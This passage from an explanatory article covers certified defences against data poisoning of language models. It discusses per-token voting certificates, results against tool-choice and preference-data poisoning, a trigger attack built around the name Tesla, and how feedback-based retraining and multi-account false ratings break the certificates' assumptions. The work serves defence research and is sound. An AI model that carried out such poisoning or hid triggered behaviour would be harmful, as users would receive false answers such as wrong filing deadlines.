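Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a conjecture. They propose that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a particular input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If a slice makes up 0.1% of the data, a learner needs about 1,000 random examples to get one from that slice, so in a training set of 100,000 the limit for the slice would be roughly 100 poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in several simple settings, including one where each input has its own unrelated label and the learner can only memorise.

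This argument is theoretical, and we know of no study that has measured margins separately for each slice. Margins in the rare slice would be wider if models could answer its questions using what they had learned from other training data. But if the slice is an exception to a general rule, most models may vote for the wrong answer even without an attack.

### Certificates for language models

A certificate for a classifier covers one choice from a short list, but a language model writes an answer token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it. If poison changes the third token, a certificate for the tenth no longer holds. To deal with this, Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The certificate for a passage is then the smallest of its tokens'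 certificates.

They distinguish stability, which means that poison cannot change the text at all, from validity, which means that it cannot produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for one token, 7 for a second and 1 for a harmful third. Changing 3 votes is enough to make the second token win, but making the harmful one win outright takes 7. Validity therefore allows larger certificates, but the operator must specify the harmful text in advance. For the weekly assistant, this would mean listing the false deadlines.

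The largest certificates came from a test in which Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to choose software tools for a task. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the system choose another valid tool call. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The voting system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running the copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3.

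The results for preference data are weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, splitting the comparisons among 20 copies of each. The table shows how often they could guarantee that the first token of an answer would not change.

| Model | 1 poisoned comparison, simple vote | 9 poisoned, simple vote | 9 poisoned, run-off vote |
|---|---|---|---|
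| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% |

Even with the run-off, the guaranteed part of an answer averaged only about one token when nine comparisons were poisoned. In the voting experiments described earlier, the attacker cast 100 or more false votes, far more than these certificates cover.

Ghitu and Wicker got much higher figures when they certified 100 prompts together and assumed that the attacker must divide one budget among them. They could guarantee that poison would not make the first token harmful in 93% to 99% of cases, even with nine poisoned comparisons. But this guarantee is again an average, so if legal questions are 1% of the prompts, a 99% guarantee allows every one of them to fail.

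Voting also helped against an actual attack that was too large for any of the certificates to cover. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, an attack involving the name Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single OLMo model and 5.7% of the time when 20 copies voted. A likely reason is that the poisoned behaviour rarely appeared in most of the copies, as it had to in order to win the vote.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the whole training process as an optimisation problem and solves it exactly, so it certifies every prediction that is safe and no others. This approach requires no vote and no change to the training method. These optimisation problems usually become very hard to solve as models grow, so the approach is unlikely to work soon for a large language model.

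### Where the assumptions fail for models trained on feedback

The impossibility theorem assumes separate groups with two possible labels. A language model shares its parameters across subjects and can give many different answers, so the figure of n/k examples doesn't apply directly. The rates that use the VC dimension, d, are also hard to apply, because d generally grows with the number of parameters in a neural network. For a model with billions of parameters, dη exceeds 1 even at tiny poisoning rates, so the formula gives no useful limit. Real data may be much easier to protect than the worst cases behind these proofs.

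Certificates by voting depend on each poisoned example reaching only one model. All the copies in Ghitu and Wicker's tests started from the same base model, and the certificates don't cover poison in that model's training data. A shared reward model that had learned from false votes would cause the same problem, because it could influence every copy.

Weekly retraining breaks the assumption in another way. If false votes change this week's assistant, it will write different answers next week, and honest users will rate those answers. A single false vote could then affect examples in many parts of the data. An operator could retrain from a clean model each week, but the new ratings would still be for answers that the poisoned version wrote.

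The certificates are also stated in numbers of examples, and one person can submit many ratings. An operator could assign all of an account's ratings to the same part of the data, so that each account could influence only one model. A 600 to 400 vote among the models would then withstand at least 99 new hostile accounts. This defense would stop the attack on filing deadlines, which needed only 11 accounts, if the vote on those questions was that clear. But with about 50 genuine ratings a week on filing deadlines, most of the 1,000 models would be trained on none of them.
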